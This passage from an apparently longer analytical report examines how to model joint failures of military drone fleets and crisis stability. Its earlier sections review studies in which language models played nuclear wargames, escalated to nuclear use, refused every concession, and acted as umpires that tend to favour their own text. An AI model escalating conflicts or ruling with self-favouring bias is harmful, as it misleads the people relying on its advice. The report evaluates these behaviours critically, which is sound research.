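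The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. But blaming intent was probably the right guess most of the time. When Claude acted above 500 on the ladder, it went further than it had announced 60 percent of the time, whereas the accident rule affected at most 15 percent of nuclear-level moves. A fair test of whether models can recognise an accident would need a game with fewer deliberate surprises.

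### Why this is not joint failure

The rule is a reasonable way to represent an isolated accident, such as a garbled order or a commander who exceeds instructions. It can't represent many platforms failing together, because each side's move for the turn is a single item. Twenty drones misfiring together would look the same as one misfiring alone.

The rule also treats each side's chance of an accident as independent. If both sides are making nuclear-level moves and each has a 10 percent chance of an accident, both will have one on the same turn 1 percent of the time. If both had bought the same faulty warning software, simultaneous accidents could happen 10 percent of the time.

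Real faults can also last for several turns. If a side has an independent 10 percent chance of an accident each turn, it will have accidents on three given consecutive turns only one time in a thousand. A software fault that took engineers three turns to find could cause accidents on all three turns every time it appeared.

The rule also cannot represent passive failures, such as a strike that never launches, because accidents only make a move more violent. The probability of an accident depends on how the player rates the risk of miscalculation, from 5 percent for a low rating to 15 percent for a high one. A player that underestimates the risk therefore has fewer accidents, which makes little sense for equipment faults.

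### What the 95 percent figure counts

In its main account of escalation, the paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 percent of these games. Later it gives the same figure for games with tactical nuclear use. Commentators often cite the figure as the share of games in which nuclear weapons were used.

The paper's results for each model make it possible to check both. The 21 games had 42 sides, because each model also played itself.

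| Level reached | Sides, out of 42 | Games in which at least one side reached it, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) or higher | 41 | 21 |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) or higher | 32 | 20 |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850) or higher | 18 | 16 |

Both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and only one side did in the remaining game. This is consistent with at least one side reaching 450 in 20 games.

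The second figure may overstate deliberate nuclear use. The category "450 or higher" includes the options at 850 and 950, which threaten strategic nuclear attack without carrying it out. Payne notes that strategic threats came before any nuclear use three times, so a few sides may have entered the category without using a nuclear weapon. The counts also use executed actions, since they include two all-out wars under GPT-5.2 that it did not choose. An accident could also have turned another side's nuclear threat into a nuclear strike. A safer summary is that both sides signalled in 95 percent of games, and that at least one side reached the level of tactical use or beyond in 95 percent, perhaps sometimes by accident.

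### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured how much of a model's behaviour is chance. The benchmark expands 151 expert-written scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the threat. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The program ran each prompt five times per model and shuffled the options each time. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of these prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

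A single run is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves. If a model picks a nuclear option in 20 percent of runs, there is a 33 percent chance that it will pick none in five runs. In Payne's tournament, the same two models seldom played the same scenario more than once.

This affects one of his best-known results, that GPT-5.2 turned from passive to ruthless when it faced a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split that lopsided would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The rise in its median peak escalation score, from 175 to 900, is stronger evidence. But the deadline scenarios also had more alarming text. Players in one read that success required decisive nuclear action, so the deadline may not have caused the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. Payne acknowledges that he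 can't fully separate the two effects.

Some variation is welcome in a simulated leader because real leaders would also make different choices. Ideally, the simulated choices would vary as much as people's do. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with, so their results can't show whether 43 percent is too low. Consistency also doesn't imply restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

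No model chose nuclear use more often than that, yet nearly every one of Payne's games included it. Part of the difference is that the first result counts decisions and the second counts games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 32 decisions across the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 48 percent of games would include it. Reaching 95 percent would take a chance of about 9 percent per decision. The rest of the gap could come from the models, the menu of actions, the build-up of tension over a long game or the reward for escalating.

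The country's name also affected the answers. Averaged across models, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force was 31 percent when North Korea was deciding and 10 percent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines. A modeller who wants to study the effects of drones rather than national doctrine should test the same scenario with several countries, or with invented ones.

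### When information is missing

A lost command link deprives leaders of information, so a game about lost links has to give its players incomplete reports. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *WARBENCH* on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. They removed 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the tactical information and, in another test, added conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. They scored each decision on its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of the force. Performance fell sharply as the models received less information.

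Suppose a language-model leader behaves sensibly when its reports arrive and attacks when half of them are missing. Lost links might make leaders dangerous in general, or language models might just make poor decisions from incomplete briefings. Giving the same incomplete briefings to a small group of officers would help to distinguish these explanations. Telling the model in every run which reports are missing might also help, since a real commander would usually know that a drone had stopped reporting.

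The scenarios were tactical and the score measured decision quality, so the result can't predict how often a model would escalate. But it means a model's good record in games with complete information is weak evidence of how it would play with broken links.

### Objectives or training data?

Researchers disagree about why language models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. The private discussions in which officials express doubts are seldom in the training data.

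League and Dawson suspect instead that the game's objectives cause escalation. In the first version of their border-crisis game, the states went no further than nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons, but the states did not carry out even demonstrations. Nuclear use came only after one side was given the explicit goal of winning the dispute.

The two explanations are compatible. Training data alone can't explain why behaviour changed between versions of the same game, but it could explain why a model playing to win a border dispute turns to nuclear weapons instead of, say, a blockade.

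Payne's results also fit the idea that objectives matter. His models never chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, which he finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make concessions harder to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under his scoring, a side that conceded would usually have lost territory to an opponent that didn't.

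League and Dawson point out that their game differed from his in at least two ways. Their players had no set goals at first, and they described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. An experiment could test all four combinations of goal or no goal and menu or no menu. Twenty games of each combination would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 30 percentage points from either change. Repeating the experiment with several models would show whether the effect depends on training.

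Until someone does this, a modeller should run each scenario with at least two objectives, such as "protect your forces" and "win the dispute". If a shared drone fault leads to war only under the second, the result depends on the objective as well as the fault.

### One model in every seat

Using one model for both players and the umpire is convenient, but it gives all three the same blind spots. Suppose each of three people has a 30 percent chance of overlooking the possibility that a software fault made twenty drones fire at once. If their errors are independent, all three overlook it in 2.7 percent of games. If a model with the same chance of error fills all three roles and makes the same mistake in each, the figure rises to 30 percent. Copies of a model don't always err together, but experiments have found that their errors are strongly correlated.

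In a game with human players, someone might object that an attack looks more like a malfunction than an ordered strike. If language models play the attacker, the victim and the umpire, and all assume that the attack was ordered, nobody objects and the record shows all three in agreement. Running the game a thousand times won't expose the assumption, because every run shares it.

The result can also depend on which model is used. In Payne's scenario about a test of alliances, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in a game of 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A modeller who had used only GPT-5.2 might have concluded that the crisis was stable.

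Language-model umpires bring a further danger in open-ended games, where players can try anything they can describe. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) addresses such games. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that the model's words in these games determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. Suppose a player orders its drones to "neutralise" a patrol boat. One umpire might rule that the drones jam the boat's radio, and another that they sink the boat. The second ruling escalates the conflict even though no player chose to escalate, and the next player then responds to the sinking.

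Matlin's list of failures includes rulings that nobody can examine and escalation that comes from the umpire. Payne avoided both by using published rules instead of a language-model umpire. But his formula still favoured the side that escalated further, so replacing the model with rules does not make the umpiring neutral.

### Borrowing from human umpires

Wargamers have spent two centuries working out how much freedom to give an umpire. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) proposes applying their methods to AI judges and tests some of those methods on 378 player actions from nine games. The players followed a script, and the umpire set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach for each action to succeed.

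Epstein compared three adjudication methods using the same die rolls. Under rigid adjudication, a rulebook set the number. Under semi-rigid adjudication, an AI could adjust the rulebook's number, and under free adjudication, the AI set the number itself. When the same AI ruled on the same actions a second time, 3 to 6 percent of outcomes changed under the semi-rigid method and 14 to 16 percent under the free one. The choice of AI mattered less than its freedom in this test, since switching to an AI from another company raised the share of changed outcomes by only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm even that increase.

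At those rates, a second semi-rigid ruling would change the outcomes of about two of the 42 actions in a game, and a second free ruling would change about six. A few changes can overturn a conclusion. One of the exercise's published findings rested on only 15 rulings. If each independently had a 15 percent chance of changing, there would be a 91 percent chance of at least one change.

Averages hid some of these changes. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes differed by only eight, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. The recorded level of disagreement among the judges did not indicate which rulings were fragile.

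Epstein recommends choosing the method before choosing the AI, and publishing an "adjudication statement" that explains how the umpire worked, including how often it ruled differently on the same case and how many rulings each conclusion depended on. Other practices of human umpires are also easy to copy, such as recording a reason for every ruling and rotating the umpire. Rotation would be especially useful when a model is also playing, because earlier research found that AI judges tend to favour text they generated themselves.

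All this measures whether rulings are stable, but as Epstein makes clear, it can't show whether they are right. For example, a rulebook that treats every drone's failure as independent will give the same wrong ruling every time. The best arrangement for malfunctions is probably a semi-rigid one in which a program draws the shared faults at random, a language model interprets unusual moves within set limits, and a person checks any ruling that starts or widens the fighting.

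### Should anyone rely on these games?

Matlin argues that wargames using language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin also says that open-ended games should be used today to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions, and that neither these games nor ordinary benchmarks are enough to make a safety case.

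This standard is stricter than most human wargames or combat simulations meet, and many of those have informed policy on thin evidence. The difference is partly justified because human players can explain themselves afterwards and may notice that a scenario makes no sense, while a language model can produce thousands of fluent but mistaken games. Still, a full safety case seems excessive for a run meant only to suggest scenarios for people to play. It seems reasonable when a planner wants to cite the results as a reason to buy or deploy a system, or to fire a weapon.

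Panda and Reddie object to the method itself, arguing that wargames exist to study human judgement and that games between language models are evidence about language models rather than people. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would not capture how strange people are. Both objections are strong when the question is what a president would do after a drone misfires, but weaker when the leaders being modelled would have AI advisers, because the advisers' behaviour is then part of the crisis. League and Dawson use this argument to support including AI systems in wargames, provided that researchers calibrate the players and the games.

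Payne thinks language models could explore far more crises than human players ever will, but only if researchers can establish where the models' reasoning resembles people's and where it doesn't. To check this for malfunctions, researchers could start with the Stanford game, which already has human results. If a model responds very differently from the human teams after one destroyer misfires, it is a poor guide to how people would respond if twenty drones did.

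Wargames can also mix human and AI players. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which an AI played Russia against a NATO team. The AI had to make a single national decision each turn and weigh its objectives against the risk of escalation. The exercise was meant to evaluate the AI as an adversary. Panda and Reddie accept more modest uses, such as drafting scenarios, checking them for contradictions, helping umpires judge an unexpected move and searching players' transcripts for patterns.

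A practical test suggested in Defense One (2025) is whether anyone can cross-check the results. The risk is greatest when designers build a new kind of game to explore a problem they don't understand well, as with a language-model game about joint failure.

Like other simulations, language models are therefore most safely used to search for cases worth playing out with people. A false alarm would waste one session. A danger that the models consistently miss is harder to deal with because the output would not reveal it. Designers can guard against this by also giving the human players a few randomly chosen cases, including some that ended peacefully in every language-model run.

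## Stress-testing for joint failure

A stress test runs a model under harsh conditions to find out when its output changes. For joint failure, the aim is to find the combinations of faults that turn a manageable incident into a disaster.

Suppose 24 of the armed drones from the earlier damage example, each carrying four missiles, patrol a strait during a crisis. A drone with a targeting fault attacks a wrong target every ten minutes. Its controllers need twenty minutes to stop it, or longer if the command links are down, because these drones continue their task without a link.

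### The order of the tests

1. Fix the outcome to avoid, in terms the program can count. "Escalation" is too vague, but "20 or more wrong attacks in one patrol" will do. Fixing it before the first run prevents anyone from moving the line to suit the results.
2. List the shared causes, using the inventory of parts, data, suppliers and conditions that platforms have in common.
3. Inject each fault at several sizes and moments.
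4. Vary the failure correlation ρ while holding the average failure rate fixed.
5. Search backwards from the outcome for the smallest joint failure that produces it.
6. Repeat all this with the other side's systems failing too.

Injecting a fault means switching it on deliberately instead of waiting for the program to draw it at random. A modeller might apply each fault to 1, 5, 12 and 24 drones at four moments: before the crisis, during the stand-off, just after the first shot and just after a ceasefire. Doing this for the seven shared items in the earlier inventory gives 112 cases, or 11,200 runs at 100 runs each. The timing of a fault can matter as much as the number of drones it affects. A targeting fault does no harm while there is nothing nearby to misidentify, and an outage matters most when commanders are trying to recall the drones.

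If a modeller varies the correlation by simply adding a shared fault to the existing failure rate, more drones fail on average, and nobody can tell whether the result changed because more drones failed or because they failed together. The table therefore keeps the average fixed, with each drone having a targeting fault on 2 percent of patrols. A shared fault affects all 24 drones.

| Failure correlation ρ | Average number of faulty drones | Chance of five or more at once |
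|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 1.4% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 makes five or more faults about twenty times as likely, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 multiplies the chance by only about seven. Including a small correlation therefore matters more here than determining whether the true value is 0.4 or 0.7.

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works backwards to find what could cause it. Banks use this method to work out what could make them collapse. For the drone patrol, the possible causes of failure depend on how long the drones stay out of control.

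| Time until people regain control | Wrong attacks per faulty drone | Fewest faulty drones that make 20 wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 20 |
| 20 minutes (working links) | 2 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 7 |
| 40 minutes or more | 4 | 5 |

A long outage halves the number of faulty drones needed, from ten to five. The missiles are gone after 40 minutes, so a longer outage does not make this outcome worse. Based on the table, one possible remedy is to arm each drone with two missiles, so that it would take at least ten faulty drones however long the outage lasted.

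If more failures always make the outcome more likely, the modeller can search quickly by testing 12 failed drones, then 6 or 18, and continuing to halve the gap, which takes about five tests for a fleet of 24. This shortcut fails if the danger is greatest at an intermediate number of failures. For example, an opponent might recognise strange behaviour by all 24 drones as a malfunction but mistake the same behaviour by eight of them for a raid. Testing every number of failures at least once is safer. Which platforms fail can matter too, as in Tryhorn's air-defence scenario, where cutting off the commander alone was as bad as cutting the whole network.

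The last step is to model an incident in which both sides' systems fail, perhaps because of interference with the satellite navigation they both use. The limit of 20 wrong attacks depended on opposing leaders being able to count the attacks, watch the drones turn back and take a phone call. If their own network is down, they might retaliate after eight unexplained attacks, which two faulty drones can carry out.

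### Why ordinary runs miss rare events

An event with a 1 percent chance per game has only a 21 percent chance of appearing at all in 24 games, the number that Cancian and colleagues played for their Taiwan study. If it never appears, its true rate could still be about 12 percent, because at that rate a set of 24 games would have a 5 percent chance of not including it. As a rough guide, after n runs without an event, its rate could be as high as 3/n.

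Computer runs are cheaper, but the numbers grow quickly. To estimate an event of probability p with a typical relative error e, a modeller needs about

n = (1 − p) / (p × e²)

runs. For an event with a chance of 1 in 10,000 and an error of 10 percent, that is about a million runs, of which about 100 will contain the event. Even then, the estimate falls within 10 percent of the true value only about two times in three. Raising that to 95 times in 100 takes nearly four million runs.

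### Forcing the event

Importance sampling makes a rare event common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose a shared targeting fault affects one patrol in 10,000. The modeller forces it to occur in half of the runs, which is 5,000 times too often. Each run with the fault therefore gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and each run without it gets a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or just under 2. To estimate the chance of an outcome, the program adds up the weights of the runs in which it happened and divides by the total number of runs.

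If 300 of 1,000 forced runs end in 20 or more wrong attacks, and none of the other 1,000 runs do, the estimated probability of that outcome is 300 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or 3 in 100,000. The estimate's typical relative error is about 5 percent. Ordinary sampling would need more than ten million runs to match that precision.

The precision applies only to the forced event. A single bad outcome in the 1,000 runs without the fault would add about 100 in 100,000 to the estimate, more than thirty times the fault's contribution. Finding none shows only that the rate without the fault is probably below 0.3 percent. A modeller should therefore report the results with and without the fault separately, and do more runs without it if that rate matters.

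The result also depends on the assumption that the fault affects one patrol in 10,000. If engineers later decide that it affects one in 1,000, the weight rises to 0.002 and the estimate to 30 in 100,000. Storing the unweighted results is useful because analysts can then update the estimate without repeating any runs.

### Searching for likely paths to failure

Forcing a fault works when the modeller knows which one to force. But there are 42,504 ways to choose which five of 24 drones fail, and more once the timing and length of each outage are included. Adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to search these combinations. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision avoidance, to find plausible ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close despite the warning system on board.

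The algorithm takes over the draws that the simulation would otherwise make at random. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a late message, a sensor error or a new fault, and the simulation plays out the consequences. A score then tells the algorithm how well it did:

score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … − penalty

Each p is the probability of one disturbance, so more likely sequences score higher. The penalty applies only if the run ends without the bad outcome, and it is smaller if the run came close. Over many runs, the algorithm learns which disturbances bring the outcome nearer while lowering the sequence's probability as little as possible.

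Suppose one path to 20 wrong attacks combines a shared fault that has a chance of 1 in 1,000 with a long outage that has a chance of 1 in 20. The chance of both is 1 in 20,000. Another path needs the same outage and separate faults in five particular drones, each with a chance of 1 in 100, which gives a joint chance of 5 in a trillion. The algorithm will rank the first path far higher. A reverse stress test would not distinguish the two paths, because both involve at least five faulty drones. Yet the path with fewer faulty drones is far less likely.

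If the simulation has no variable for shared faults, however, the first path doesn't exist, so the algorithm will return the second, and its tiny probability will look reassuring. Adaptive stress testing can find combinations that the designers overlooked, but not causes that they left out of the simulation. It also finds individual paths rather than the total risk, which can be large if there are many unlikely paths. Deliberate enemy actions such as jamming have no natural probability, so it's better to fix them during each search and vary them between searches.

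### When nobody knows the probabilities

For a new fleet, any estimate of the chance of a shared fault may be little more than a guess. In exploratory modelling, analysts run the simulation over a wide range of assumptions and map which ones lead to the outcome being studied, without claiming to know which are true. With five uncertain inputs, such as ρ, fault size, outage length, the time controllers need and how readily leaders suspect a malfunction, four values of each give 1,024 combinations, or about 100,000 runs at 100 runs per combination.

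The result is a boundary between safe and unsafe assumptions, like the table of outage times and faulty drones but with more dimensions. If 300 of the 1,024 combinations end badly, that 29 percent is not the probability of a bad ending, because the grid weights implausible values as heavily as plausible ones. The boundary does show which assumptions matter. If the outcome changes with outage length but hardly at all with ρ, engineers should measure outages first.

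A planner can also compare choices across the whole map. Halving the number of missiles would help wherever outages are long, even if nobody agrees how common long outages are. But it would weaken the drones in a real battle, so the comparison needs a second outcome, such as the number of patrols that fail to stop an attack.

### Failures between people and machines

A list of faulty components omits the ways in which people and AI systems can mislead each other. Structured failure analysis looks for these before anyone builds the system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose five steps:

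1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, each as a repeating cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures at each point.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

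When a machine gives a person information, the analyst asks whether the person will use it as the designer intended, or misuse, abuse or ignore it. The analyst also checks whether the machine's output is accurate, whether it is persistently biased, and whether the same input always gives the same answer. Finally, the analyst checks how the machine responds to small changes in the input, how it handles uncertainty, and how it performs at the edge of the conditions it was built for.

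The worked example is an invented air traffic control assistant that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. One failure considered is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. The analysis traces this failure forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes. The controller may ignore the assistant from then on, or accept its advice without understanding it. The cause may be unusual data or an algorithm that changes its answer after every small update.

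The drone patrol could have the same problem. If the software marks a boat as hostile whenever its estimate exceeds 50 percent, an estimate that wavers between 49 and 51 will make the label flicker on the controller's screen. One remedy is to apply the label above 60 percent and remove it only below 40, though a mistaken label then takes longer to clear. Testers can easily inject either a flickering label or a mistaken one that is slow to clear into a simulation.

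Larwood and colleagues analyse a single team of person and machine and leave the tracing to the analyst's judgement. To model joint failure, the modeller has to add the habits that controllers share. For example, after a week of false alarms, controllers could all learn to dismiss a true one.

### What the official rules ask for

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the directive was last updated in January 2023. That version defines a failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The causes it lists include degraded communications, coding errors, jamming, human error and unexpected situations on the battlefield.

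Under its testing rules, weapons have to work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and testers have to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. After a weapon's first operational tests, they have to check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commanders intended has to end the attack or get further input from an operator. If the link to the operator is down, the weapon can only end the attack, so a stress test should check that the simulated weapon does so.

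The directive requires that people can deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, though it does not use the term "loss of control". It has no specific test for a lost link or for many weapons failing together. Its goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it gives no figure for those levels. A low failure rate per weapon could satisfy that wording even if all the failures happened on the same day.

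Senior officials must also review and approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised defences that protect bases or crewed ships from saturation attacks, but the testing rules still cover them. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, which made the update due by 3 September. Nearly three weeks after that date, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the existing senior review as in force. Anyone who cites the 2023 wording should first check for a newer version.

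The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days and planning for an AI test range, if money is available. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An armed drone that keeps flying its mission after losing its link would not meet that definition. The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which forces depend. The provision covers AI systems, but the Starlink cut-off in Ukraine is a good reason to test for the same risk in networks.

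*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and write the directive's review process into law. The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository may be the most valuable part for modellers, provided it records which platforms failed together and in what order.

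CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that selects targets and directs many platforms, as well as the drones themselves. That seems right for joint failure, because every drone in a fleet could pass an individual test while an error in the software that commands them all goes undetected.

It is less clear who will do the testing. Liang reports that the draft gives much of the work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for career fields, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but none for testing. The gap already existed in 2020, when Konaev, Chahal and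 colleagues found in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* that most of the military's research programmes on autonomy and AI did not mention safety or security attributes. They recommended wargames about the risks of people working with AI.

Stress tests also have to keep pace with development. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than building its next version, and that small changes to the training data can significantly alter its behaviour. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms so that review runs alongside development. By automating the whole set of injected faults, the modeller can run each new software version through it overnight instead of assuming that results for version 4.1 still hold for 4.2.

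### Checking the model against the world

Validating a model means checking whether it represents reality well enough for its purpose. Modellers can't compare a simulated war with one that hasn't happened, but they can check parts of the model against recorded incidents. For each incident, they calculate the probability, under the model, of an event at least that bad. The Starlink outage that stranded two dozen Navy boats rules out models in which links fail independently, but it is much less useful for choosing between a model in which the network is down 0.5 percent of the time and one in which it is down 2 percent, because such an outage is only four times as likely under the second.

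A modeller can't test a model against an incident used to set its inputs. Few incidents are on record, so it makes sense to hold some back, build the model from the rest and see whether it allows for the ones held back.

Public records are also a biased sample. Reddie and colleagues note that known cyberattacks probably overrepresent simple ones, because governments keep sophisticated operations secret. Reports of malfunctions are probably biased too, since a boat that capsizes in front of witnesses is more likely to reach the newspapers than a swarm that fails on a closed range. Public incidents are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

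Publishing the assumptions lets others find mistakes. A useful release includes the code, the lost-link rules, the random seeds and every input, with its source or a note that it is a guess. If the inputs are secret, the modeller can publish the program with invented values and state the range of input values over which the conclusion holds.

Outsiders can run a model's code with the same starting numbers to confirm that it produced the published results. They can also rebuild the model from its written description, which takes far more work but can expose assumptions that exist only in the code. Neither check is fully independent, because separate teams working from one specification can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students showed. At least one outsider should therefore question the specification itself.

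Games with human players need a further check because small design choices affect how people play. In SIGNAL, a nuclear game that Reddie and colleagues helped create, players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although neither was labelled that way. A second group should therefore play with a different map. Reddie and colleagues also warn that giving players more options means running more games to get a statistically significant result, so a repeat should not add options without adding players.

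### A reviewer's checklist

1. Can the program count the outcome to avoid, and did the designers fix it before the first run?
2. Does every order and every report travel over a link that can fail?
3. Which shared parts, data, suppliers and conditions did the designers inject as faults, and which did they leave out?
4. Does the average failure rate stay the same when ρ changes?
5. What is the smallest joint failure that produces the outcome, and did the search vary which platforms fail as well as how many?
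6. What happens if the other side's systems fail in the same hour?
7. How many runs contain each rare event, and what probability did the designers assume for it?
8. How long do controllers and leaders take to learn of a failure that the program registers at once?
9. Which recorded incidents does the model allow for without anyone having tuned it to them?
10. Who outside the project has rerun it, and on which software version?

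The second question is the one a reviewer can settle fastest, by cutting every link and seeing whether anything changes. A test log for the drone patrol might contain this entry:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Cut all command links for one hour, starting when the fault appears |
| Settings | 24 drones, all with the targeting fault; lost-link behaviour "continue" |
| Expected result | 96 wrong attacks, because no recall order can arrive |
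| Actual result | 48 wrong attacks, the same as with working links |
| Cause | The recall command changed each drone's status directly, without checking its link |
| Repair | Recall orders now go through the same message queue as all other orders |
| Result after repair | 96 wrong attacks |
| Effect on findings | With links down, five faulty drones are enough to make 20 wrong attacks; the earlier version gave ten |

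## Drawing conclusions about crisis stability

Crisis stability depends on whether leaders would feel pressed to strike first. A simulation of a drone patrol measures losses, delays and wrong attacks, but not this pressure. To draw conclusions about crisis stability from its results, a modeller has to decide how bad each outcome would be and estimate what leaders believe about their opponent.

### The first-strike threshold

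Suppose a leader can either strike now or wait. Let F be the cost of a war that the leader starts, S the cost of being struck first, and p the leader's estimate of the chance that the other side is about to strike. Striking costs F. Waiting costs S if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected cost is p × S. A leader who wants the lower expected cost strikes first if

p > F/S

A high threshold makes a crisis more stable, because the leader has to be more certain that the other side will attack before striking first. If F is 60 and S is 100, in any units, the threshold is 0.60. The modeller estimates F and S by simulating the war twice, once with each side striking first, and estimates p from the part of the model that represents what leaders see and how they interpret it.

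Now suppose all of the leader's drones depend on one satellite network, which the opponent could knock out in its opening attack. This shared weakness raises S to 150, and the threshold falls to 0.40. The crisis has become less stable, although neither side's intentions have changed.

The same drones might also fail together when their own side attacks. If a first strike has a 25 percent chance of failing, and failure means a loss of 150, then F is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 150, or 82.5, and the threshold returns to 0.55. With a one-in-three chance of failure, the threshold would return to 0.60.

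Joint failure can therefore encourage or discourage a first strike, depending on what triggers the failure. A weakness that only an enemy attack exposes raises S alone, which makes striking first more attractive. A fault that could appear in any large operation also raises F, which makes striking first riskier. A single failure correlation ρ doesn't distinguish these cases, so the modeller should apply each shared fault in both versions of the war.

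The rule uses what leaders believe, which may be wrong. If nobody has noticed that the drones depend on one network, the leader's threshold stays at 0.60. A brief outage in the middle of a crisis could then reveal the weakness and lower the threshold to 0.40 within hours. If only the opponent knows about the weakness, the opponent's threshold falls instead, because it would now expect smaller losses from striking first.

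Leaders may also not calculate at all. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) used invented scenarios and research on human reasoning to work out how a leader might come to order a nuclear first strike. Most of the paths he found involved desperation and fatalism, such as a belief that total war was inevitable and imminent. He expected leaders in a crisis to give great weight to the worst case, or to the best case when they were desperate for hope, while peacetime analysts concentrated on the expected case.

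The spread of outcomes matters even when the average stays the same. Suppose being struck first causes a loss of 90 nine times out of ten, and a loss of 190 the other time, when the network also fails. The average loss is still 100, so a leader who uses the average has a threshold of 0.60, while one who fixes on the worst case has a threshold of 60/190, or 0.32. A rare joint failure can therefore lower a frightened leader's threshold even if it barely changes the average.

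### Using forces before they fail

Waiting isn't free for a side that expects to lose its forces anyway. If W is the cost of waiting when no attack comes, the threshold becomes

(F − W)/(S − W)

With F at 60, S at 100 and W at 20, the threshold is 0.50 instead of 0.60. With S at 150, it is 0.31.

*Assessing the Dangers*, a report for the Arms Control Association (Klare, 2023), describes how a state that detects interference with its nuclear command systems during a major crisis might conclude that an attack has begun and launch its nuclear weapons rather than risk losing them.

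For drones, the pressure depends on how quickly they fail. A shared fault that disables the whole fleet at once leaves leaders nothing to attack with. A cascade that has disabled a third of the fleet and is still spreading is more dangerous, because leaders have a reason to hurry and still have the means to attack. The pressure also depends on the expected repair time. If engineers think the network will be back within an hour, W is close to zero, provided that the leaders hear this and believe it.

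A fault in conventional forces can also reach nuclear ones because the major powers use some of the same early-warning and communications links for both, which Acton calls "entanglement". According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and a very large number of other military networks and sensors feed or could feed into the nuclear enterprise. A modeller's inventory of shared parts should therefore record, for each item, whether any nuclear warning or command function depends on it.

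### An index for both sides

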